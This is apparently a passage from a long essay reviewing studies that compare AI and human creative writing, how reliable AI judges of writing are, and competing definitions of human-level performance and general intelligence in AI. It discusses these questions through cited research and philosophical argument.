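General readers see little difference between amateur fiction and stories by more recent models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 115 raters, who ranged from professors to people outside universities, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing their source. The AI stories averaged 3.27 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

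The AI stories had a clearer lead on elaboration (3.54 to 3.17) and on authenticity (3.50 to 3.27), which meant a genuine and personal voice. The human stories scored higher only on surprise, and that gap could also be due to chance. But each story had only about two ratings. Nine in ten raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the human stories in a translation by Gemini, so some may have been judging Gemini's prose rather than the human writers'.

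*The New York Times* ran a much larger but looser test in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took its quiz, and 54% preferred the AI passages to the human ones. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude had picked the human passages, not all of them especially good, before writing its own versions. The passages were also short and isolated. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) suggests that longer ones, which have to stay coherent, would probably favour people for now.

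AI's biggest lead has been in poetry. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated five poems by well-known poets and five by a model. On a seven-point scale for quality, the model's poems averaged 5.30 and the poets' averaged 4.18. The model was GPT-3.5, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have been a better poet than the people it beat, so the result probably reflects a taste for poems that are easy to follow.

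Other studies of poetry find something closer to a tie. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers gave largely similar ratings to haiku by people and by models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) tested a more literary audience of 50 humanities students and graduates. They took 54% of the poems by established poets for human work, and 52% of those by an AI poet called Naomi Efron. So they couldn't tell the two apart, but they may not have liked them equally.

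Humour is harder to test because people disagree so much about what is funny. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines, and all three preferred the same joke in only 31.7% of pairs. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed 25% of the time. With so few judges, a difference between people and models would have to be very large to be convincing.

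Long fiction has a similar problem. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had people rate ten AI-written books averaging 49,000 words. Even though the raters read only five passages from each book, their agreement was just 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings covered no human novels, so they can't show whether readers would prefer those to the AI-written books.

The best evidence on longer prose comes from translation. A translator doesn't have to invent a plot, but does have to keep the prose good over many pages. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), people read openings of about 8,000 words from 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in two English translations, one by a professional and one by a strong AI system. They found the AI version acceptable but preferred the professional's. This is the only comparison in this section at that length and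 the only one in which the human's version won, as we would expect if FlowingData's guess is right.

### The same text with a different label

None of these readers knew who had written what, but people who buy a novel usually see an author's name on the cover. To measure how much the name matters, researchers give everyone the same text and change only who they say wrote it.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report the largest set of such tests, 16 experiments with 27,491 people. People rated a piece of creative writing lower when they thought a model had written it or helped write it, partly because it then seemed less authentic. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's business school.

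*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable drop in ratings when a story was credited to AI. It gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each reader saw the story credited to an invented human author, to Claude or to no one. Average ratings were 4.72 out of 7 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with neither.

The two results are compatible. A penalty of 6% would be about 0.3 points on this scale, and with so few readers, the AI label's true effect could be anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a bonus of about 0.2. The label did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human author and six for Claude, and those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while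 those who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

A blind test measures which text people prefer when they aren't told who wrote it. A label test keeps the text the same and changes the stated author, so it measures how much the supposed author matters but can't show whether AI writes well. Raj makes this point himself in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. You need both results to know what readers would choose in a bookshop that labelled its books honestly.

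A rough calculation suggests that an AI's lead in a blind test may disappear once readers know the source, depending on how large the lead is. In the poetry experiment, the AI poems led by 1.12 points when readers weren't told who wrote them. Telling other readers that the poems were by named poets instead of an AI program raised the ratings by 0.81 points. If the two effects simply add up, correctly labelled AI poems would still be about 0.3 points ahead. But a 6.2% penalty would cut the creativity score of Tutone and colleagues' AI stories from 3.27 to 3.07, below the human stories' 3.16.

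Even in a blind test, readers guess who the author is. People who knew nothing about the origin of the poems rated those they took for human work 0.89 points higher than those they took for AI work, nearly the same gap that the labels produced. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged 50 pictures. The data can't show whether people liked a work more because they thought a person had made it, or thought so because they liked it.

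Readers' guesses about whether AI wrote a book matter most in places like Amazon, where any title might be AI-written and buyers can't check. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), distrust of AI writing develops in settings like these, where human and AI writing are mixed. It can also hurt human authors, since a suspicious reader may mistake their books for AI-written ones.

### Whose judgement counts?

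If work is desirable when its intended readers value it, the obvious test is to ask them. General readers, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues regard as closer to the book-buying public than the experts are, preferred the AI's prose even without fine-tuning. On this view, an expert who dislikes a popular story is only expressing a professional taste, perhaps a narrow one. One writer whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed thought that American writing programmes make prose uniform in much the same way as AI does.

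Defenders of expertise argue that casual readers miss too much. Mirowski and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that writers who have worked with models complain of clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings. In the imitation study, general readers mostly praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow, while experts pointed to particular lines and explained the effect of an image or a narrator's point of view. One general reader voted against an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asking "Why are the sentences so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for very long sentences.

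The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted passages, agreement was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers, where 0 is again chance. Low agreement can reflect different tastes rather than mistakes, but it makes the general readers' average preference of 57% a poor guide to what any one of them would choose.

The strongest evidence against the experts' case is that they preferred machine prose after fine-tuning, and agreed with one another even more than before. If they could detect something that machine prose always lacks, they should have kept rejecting it. One of them conceded in the interviews to having looked mainly for readability, perhaps at the expense of something newer. The experts' complaints therefore apply to the way chatbots write by default, and may not apply to every model. Nobody has tested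 these complaints where they matter most, because a 450-word passage has no real ending and little room for subtext.

The *New York Times* quiz took the experts' side. It told readers who preferred the human passages that they were either lucky or "sharply attuned" to great writing, and told those who preferred the AI's only that the gap was closing. *Hot take problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this reveals more about the newspaper's opinions than about the reader's taste. The objection is fair. Most readers may have worse taste than a minority, but the quiz scored them without giving an argument for that.

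Another argument against relying on readers' votes is that part of a work's value lies in its having an author, which would hold even if AI prose were flawless. Several of the writers turned to this idea after learning that they had preferred AI passages. One said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side". The label experiments support this, because people valued the same words less when they were labelled as AI-written. Another writer described writing as a way of seeing or thinking, which writers give up by leaving the work to a machine. That is a loss to the writer, but a reader could enjoy the resulting book just as much either way.

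This is a prejudice only if the text is all that matters, and people care about the history of many things they value. A forged painting loses most of its price once the forgery is discovered, though it looks the same as before. A harder objection is that readers respond to the author they believe in, who may not exist. Among the people in the picture test who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of those thought a person had made it. An AI novel published under a false name could likewise give readers the feeling of contact with another mind.

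The argument from authorship is strongest as a reason to tell readers when a model wrote a text. A reader who pays for human writing and gets unlabelled model output has lost something she wanted, even if she never finds out, but that doesn't mean she was wrong to like the writing.

Some people also seem happy to read fiction that no other person wrote. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that more than a third of the chatbot conversations it examined involved generating fiction, including original stories, roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. These users knew a model was writing, but they also chose the characters and steered the plot, so they may have valued the result as partly their own. They might still want a human author for a novel they didn't help create.

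### Why AI judges can't settle it

Tutone and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rate their 200 stories. It gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality and value, while the human stories averaged 4.90, 4.68 and 4.65. People's ratings had shown no significant difference between the two groups.

Llama was not much better at telling good human stories from bad ones. The correlation between its ranking of those stories and people's (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.23 for creativity and only 0.01 for surprise. The highest was 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on how much detail a story contains. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the human averages are unreliable, which would lower any judge's correlation. But that can't explain why Llama gave all 100 AI stories full marks. A newer or larger model might do better.

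Labels can push AI judges the other way, towards human writing. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) tested people and models on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many styles. Labelling a text as human-written raised people's preference for it by 13.7 percentage points and models' preference by 34.3 points. So an AI judge may favour machine writing in a blind test but mark it down heavily once the byline is shown.

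*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge creativity, and asked six models, mostly small and cheap ones, how important each was. On average, the models rated 17 as important. Novelty came first, usefulness counted only in part, and brand, fashion and mass appeal came near the bottom. A model with these priorities is likely to overrate work that is original but makes no sense, which the standard definition of creativity was meant to exclude.

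The models' ratings matched people's only moderately. On 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water, the models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with that of three trained human judges, so the two shared about a quarter of their variation. The models with the broadest standards came closest to the human judges. In another experiment, adding one sentence about matters such as the brand or the market led people to rate Kickstarter products as more creative but barely changed the models' ratings. That could make models fairer when only the idea should count, as in a first look at scientific proposals, but it makes them a poor substitute for the public.

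Studies of other kinds of writing have found similar problems. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), which used a Japanese game of comic answers called *oogiri*, models gave high marks to irrelevant replies that people didn't find funny at all. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared an AI judge with human readers on 15 long stories and found that they agreed least about style and creativity. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, concludes that AI judges are good at ranking story-writing systems but much worse at judging individual stories.

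Better training can narrow the gap. The survey describes a small model trained on readers' reviews that matched human ratings of book-length stories more closely than GPT-4o did. But that model learned the taste of people who write reviews. A judge trained on the 28 experts' choices would have rejected most of the prompted passages, while one trained on the general readers' choices would have accepted most of them. Someone therefore has to choose which readers' preferences to use before training begins.

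## Is the average person the right bar?

The average person is a very low bar for professional work and a fairly high one for some everyday abilities. Most people have never studied law, operated on a patient or written a string quartet, so a client learns almost nothing from the fact that a model drafts a better contract than the average adult. But the same adult can remember next week what a colleague told her today, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 a score of zero for that ability.

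### How far apart the bars are

An invented example illustrates the distances. A country has ten million adults, one in every 200 is a lawyer, and every lawyer drafts better contracts than any non-lawyer. The last column uses Romero and colleagues' scale, on which each step up means one-tenth as many people succeed.

| Bar for drafting a contract | Adults who reach it | Steps on the scale |
|---|---|---|
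| Average adult | 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| Average lawyer | 1 in 400 | 2.6 |
| Lawyer at the 90th percentile | 1 in 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Best lawyer in the country | 1 in 10 million | 7.0 |
| Composite of all the lawyers' best work | Nobody | No limit |

Raising the bar from the average adult to the average lawyer adds 2.3 steps, and raising it from there to a lawyer at the 90th percentile adds only 0.7 more. Whether the reference group includes untrained people therefore matters more than whether the bar is the average lawyer or one at the 90th percentile.

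A composite takes the best performance on each task, regardless of who produced it. Suppose ten equally good lawyers each draft the same ten contracts, and a judge picks the best version of each. On average, each lawyer writes one of the winners and loses to the composite on the other nine. A model could be somewhat better than any of the lawyers and still lose to the composite on most contracts.

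ARC Prize, which tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, had to change a similar bar. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of games scored on how few actions a player takes to finish each level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the original baseline was the second-best human performance. No level could earn more than 100%, so a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. Even the top player could fall short of "human" performance, sometimes because of one unlucky early choice. ARC Prize has since made the baseline less sensitive to exceptional results.

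### A bar that a real person could meet

In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue for a bar that individual people could meet. People are the one agreed example of general intelligence, and nobody is an expert in every field. A definition that requires expertise in every field excludes every person, so it can't be a definition of general intelligence.

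This is a good argument against using a composite of experts to decide whether a system is generally intelligent, but it is less relevant to achievement in a profession. Average and excellent lawyers both exist, so the argument doesn't rule out holding a model's legal work to either standard. It also doesn't settle which person should set the bar.

According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. A system at the lowest level can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that leading models already meet all but the superhuman level.

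Very few people could win an olympiad gold medal, so expert-level performance can't be a requirement for general intelligence. It works better as evidence, just as a degree is evidence about a job applicant. But medals and doctoral problems show what a model does best. A model could win every medal and still forget each conversation as soon as it ended, which only a memory test would reveal.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea that people are general. Human abilities fit the environments and cultures people grow up in, and people fail at tasks that are trivial for a machine, such as large-scale arithmetic. "Human-level" is therefore "a sociological comparison" that depends on which people and tasks someone chooses. That seems right, but it is a problem only for people who want a mathematical definition. A client choosing between a model and a lawyer wants a sociological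 comparison, and needs to know which lawyers it included.

### The case for higher bars

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), finds it uninteresting that a model can beat people picked at random, because employers hire specialists. On this view, the average practitioner is the lowest bar that matters for professional work, and a firm that can afford better-than-average practitioners will set a higher one.

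Composites also matter in practice, even though no individual could match one. A company's accountant, lawyer and engineers don't have to do each other's jobs, but a single model that replaced them all would have to match each of them in their own field. The bar for replacing a workforce is therefore a composite, but of typical practitioners rather than the best person in each field.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023, later revised), an essay that argues against building AGI, labels several of these bars separately. "Weak" AGI performs at the average human level. "Partial" AGI performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks by itself, at or beyond expert level. Someone worried about losing control of AI has good reason to watch for full AGI, but an AI could put many people out of work long before reaching that level.

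A very high bar can put the expected date of AGI decades away. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that set such a bar. AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No person comes close to meeting this bar, since nobody is among the top tenth of lawyers, radiologists and film editors at once.

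The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that a median date of 2050 implies gives about a 40% chance by 2050. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

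The same experts expected much faster progress on software. Their median forecast was a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, 20 years before their date for AGI. The choice of the 90th percentile can't explain all of that gap. AI can meet a bar that covers every occupation only when it masters the most difficult one, and the survey's definition also limits cost.

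The panel may have been too cautious. Its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is good evidence that the experts underestimated progress in software, but weaker evidence about the occupations that will take longest.

Dates like these also depend on small differences in wording. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a different bar from the one in the main text. Aguilera Briones cites older forecasts in which experts gave even odds by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers. The date for the full automation of labour, which sounds much the same, was 2116, 69 years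 later.

Sometimes a lower bar is the right one. A person who can't afford a lawyer may write her own will, so the useful comparison for her is between the model's draft and her own. Google DeepMind's Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023, revised 2025). Comparing such a car with someone driving without modern safety aids would be misleading if most drivers have them. In both cases, the bar is what would happen without the AI.

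### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues set their bars by percentile. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles count only people who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

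This deals with the problem of the untrained majority, but somebody still has to decide who counts as skilled. The paper misapplies its own standard when it rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people can't draw well, so beating them is no evidence of reaching the 90th percentile of those who can.

To count as general, a system must reach a given level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues don't give an exact share of tasks, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, because individual people are also uneven and still generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues argue something similar but reach a different conclusion. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging", and their September 2025 revision still lists competent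 AGI as not yet achieved.

Morris and colleagues call a system either narrow or general, but a model that matches professionals in half of all occupations fits neither category well. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces this choice with five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. One level is for agents that can operate in most human cognitive domains.

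### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare models with a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of ability tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a model that scores 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
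|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is now several generations old, so its 57% score reflects what models could do in 2025. In early 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better when set up as an agent, especially on memory, but strongly doubted that it would reach 100%.

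GPT-5 was also closer to a typical graduate than its score of 57% suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test skills that educated people often have, "not a superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them. But their sample questions include the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a way of posing a figure) in Greek sculpture. Few educated adults could answer all three, though many could answer one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% means mastering everything tested, which goes well beyond having a degree, so real graduates would probably score lower.

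Whether workarounds count also matters when judging achievement. Developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by putting large amounts of text, such as a whole codebase, into each request. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it hides a weakness without removing it. A client has no reason to mind this, just as she has no reason to mind an architect keeping notes. The researchers' stronger objection is that the method breaks down on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context, which would affect the finished work.

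### A representative sample

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose representative sample is closest to the idea of an average person, want to compare a model with the whole range of human scores. For each of their ten faculties, evaluators would calculate the percentage of the sample that the model outperforms. They describe three profiles. A model below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A model above the median in all ten should do well in many settings. A model at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything.

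The sample excludes adults without upper secondary education, so its median is somewhat above that of all adults. That median is still a low bar for professional knowledge. For example, the faculty of memory includes legal and medical knowledge, and most people who have finished school know little of either.

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, the ten faculties don't include speed, because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues still want evaluators to measure it. Without speed, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60%, on Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities. Creativity isn't a faculty either, because people disagree so much about whether a new work is good. A model could therefore match the median person in all ten faculties and still write bad stories.

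Burnell and colleagues have published the method but no scores. Good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, so in March 2026 they announced a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to create them.

Because these schemes define the bar differently, a claim can pass one and fail another. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance, and failed under Morris and colleagues' levels and Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. The claim sounds strong because it uses the same well-educated adult as a demanding scheme, but it requires success on only "many" tasks.

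### How hard is it to be average at everything?

Being above the median in one ability is as easy as winning a coin toss. Being above it in ten is much harder. If the abilities were independent of one another, the share of people above the median in all ten would be

(½)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024

or about 0.1%. In a town of 10,000 people, only about ten would qualify.

People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. This makes the true share larger than it would be if abilities were independent, and a simple model shows by how much. In the model, each person has one number for general ability and ten for particular abilities, all drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. Each of the ten scores is the general number plus one of the particular numbers, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

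A score is above the median if it is greater than zero, which happens when the particular number is greater than minus the general number. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, minus the general number is another draw from the same curve. A person is above the median in everything only if that draw is the lowest of eleven, which has a 1 in 11 chance. With a weaker correlation of 0.3, the chance falls to about 1 in 27.

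Even when abilities are strongly related, about ten people in eleven are below the median in at least one. Requiring a model to be at least average at everything therefore sets a standard that most people don't meet. The hardest of Burnell and colleagues' profiles requires the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, which only about one person in 100,000 would reach if the correlations were 0.5.

A system above the median in all ten faculties outperforms at least half the sample in each one, but not the same half each time. Burnell and colleagues say such a system can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true only of each faculty taken alone. Under the same model, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would be better than one person in 11 at everything and worse than another one in 11 at everything. The other nine would each be better than the system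 in some faculties and worse in others.

It is still reasonable to want a model to be average at everything. Most people can avoid the work they are worst at, but a company that sells one model for every purpose can't assume that its customers will avoid the tasks the model does worst. Nearly everyone is below the median in some abilities, though, so if a model is below it in one or two, what matters is how far below.

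### Averaging a jagged profile

Suppose that a model scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, adds the scores and divides by ten:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(100<sup>9</sup> × 0)<sup>1/10</sup> = 0%

The arithmetic and geometric means rest on different assumptions about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. With an arithmetic mean they can do so completely, so ten extra points in mathematics are worth as much as ten extra points in memory. With a geometric mean, a zero on any one ability makes the whole score zero. For example, a model that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean of 0%, while a model that scores 50% on all ten gets 50% on both.

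Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but admit that it can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage. It would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises uneven profiles. It uses a family of averages:

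*M<sub>r</sub>* = ((*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + … + *x*<sub>10</sub><sup>*r*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*r*</sup>

Here the *x*s are the ten scores, and *r* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *r* is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0. When *r* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's final score is the average of *M<sub>r</sub>* over all values of *r* from −1 to 1.

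This cuts GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The 58% comes from an earlier version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. Fourati argues that the lower figures are more realistic because they are closer to the models' results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But the makers of a test choose how hard it is, and the model would have scored closer to 58% on an easier set of puzzles.

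Fourati is right that general ability requires some balance, but the 24% figure depends heavily on how the calculation handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation replaces zeros with one millionth of a perfect score. That is why Fourati's table lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16%, when it should strictly be 0%. Replacing the zero with one hundredth of a perfect score would raise the final score from 24% to about 36%.

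Most of the penalty comes from GPT-5's single zero, for memory storage. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, at 61%, but its score by Fourati's formula more than doubles, to about 55%. That increase would be justified if a little memory made a model twice as useful, but whether it does depends on the work, which neither average reflects.

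People with severe amnesia show why the weakness is hard to score. Many can still reason, talk and play music, so it would be odd to say they have no general intelligence, but they would find it very hard to manage a six-month building project. Chen and colleagues are addressing whether a mind is intelligent at all, while an employer has to consider what the job requires.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) starts from the job in this way. It estimates eight capabilities for several AI systems, including two Gemini 3 models, which had the highest overall scores. The systems' overall scores differed, but their strengths and weaknesses were similar. Language, social cognition and factual knowledge were among their strongest capabilities, while planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight)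 were among the weakest. If other models share this pattern, switching to a competitor's model will rarely fix a weakness.

For a particular job, a model's lowest score among the required abilities is often more informative than any average of all ten. A model with no sense of rhythm can still translate a contract well. But even a model that is very good at mathematics will have trouble running a building project if it can't remember on Thursday what the client ruled out on Monday.

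## Does human-level achievement show general intelligence?

When a person does something difficult well, we usually expect her to manage many other tasks too. A new lawyer who drafts a sound contract can probably also take notes in a meeting and learn the firm's billing system. We expect this because we treat the contract as evidence of intelligence. People disagree about whether good work by a model is the same kind of evidence. They disagree partly about what models can do and partly about what "intelligence" means.

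### The argument from behaviour

In their *Nature* commentary of February 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that the leading models already have general intelligence. Others had said so before. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models to ENIAC, a computer of 1945 that was far weaker than today's machines but already general-purpose. Chen and colleagues' argument runs roughly like this:

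1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and people are the agreed example of what is sufficient.
2. We recognise it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. Models now supply that evidence, both in ordinary conversation and at the level of experts.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of the evidence, so we should conclude that models have it.

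Philosophers call the last step inference to the best explanation. A doctor reasons this way when she diagnoses measles because it would explain the rash, the fever and the outbreak at the patient's school, although none of these proves it. Chen and colleagues also rely on accumulated evidence instead of a single test. They think models meet two of their three levels, the conversational and the expert, but not the superhuman level. For the conversational level, Johnson cites a March 2025 test in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged real people to be human. A trick might explain that result, but the same trick is unlikely to also explain an olympiad medal.

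The comparison with people also limits what Chen and colleagues can demand of a machine. They don't require universal expertise or a humanlike brain, and they treat speed and profitability as possible results of intelligence rather than part of it. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The change matters because many people use "AGI" for something much more demanding, such as a system that could replace most workers.

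### Parrots, bodies and oracles

Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" mean that the models recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. In Johnson's account, this objection implies that models must fail on truly new problems. That prediction has since failed in mathematics, where models have found proofs that nobody had written down before. Critics can still deny that models understand anything, but they need another reason.

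One objection to calling models generally intelligent is that they have no internal picture of the world. In passages that readers quote on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues reply that having such a picture only requires being able to say what would happen if things were different. Ali Hasan, one of those readers, objects that this ignores John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but correctly answers questions in it by following a rulebook, with no idea what his answers mean.

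Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, another Daily Nous reader, thinks this misses the point, because a body matters as a way to get feedback from one's surroundings and adapt to them, and Hawking had a body. Conner's point is stronger against a chatbot than against an agent, which can run a program, read the error message and try again. Daniel Story argues that if general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks people do, and some of those involve movement, Chen and colleagues can't consistently dismiss movement as a human peculiarity.

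They concede that models don't set their own goals and typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires autonomy, and compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately whenever anyone asks. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility. The oracle example shows that something could be intelligent without initiative, but it is less clear that it would be *generally* intelligent, since Conner and others think generality includes forming new goals when circumstances change. In many jobs, noticing what needs doing is a large part of the work.

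### Same answers, different workings

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the inference from behaviour to general intelligence. They cite a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people from those without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that this shows abstraction or flexible reasoning, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour.

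They also argue that success on benchmarks may not carry over to new conditions. Companies increasingly train models on benchmark questions or close imitations of them. In one medical study they cite, models became unstable after minor changes to the questions, but stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which makes it unclear what they based their answers on.

Their remaining complaint is that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. The term originally stood for robust, flexible competence across many environments, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to a formal definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. In symbols, an agent's intelligence is

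Υ = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub>

μ is an environment, *V*<sub>μ</sub> is the agent's expected total reward there, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could generate. An environment whose program is ten bits shorter has 1,024 times the weight, so simpler environments count for more.

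This definition fits badly with the pigeon example. The formula covers only how much an agent achieves and in which environments, not how the agent works. Anyone who adopts it can object that models succeed in too few environments, but not that success wouldn't count if it came from the wrong process.

Functionalists have a similar answer. They define a mental state by its role in connecting inputs, outputs and other mental states, regardless of what it is made of. Chen and colleagues rely on this view when they call intelligence a functional property. On this view, a difference in process is a reason to test a system more widely, because two processes that give the same answers in familiar cases may give different ones in strange cases. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends borrowing methods from research on animals and infants, who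 can't explain their answers either. But if the two processes never give different answers, a functionalist sees little reason to call only one of them intelligent.

### What has changed since February

Quattrociocchi and colleagues relied on several facts that are now out of date. They wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning, but the time horizons METR measures have lengthened considerably since then. They also discounted the early Erdős results as recombination, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has weakened that argument. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines.

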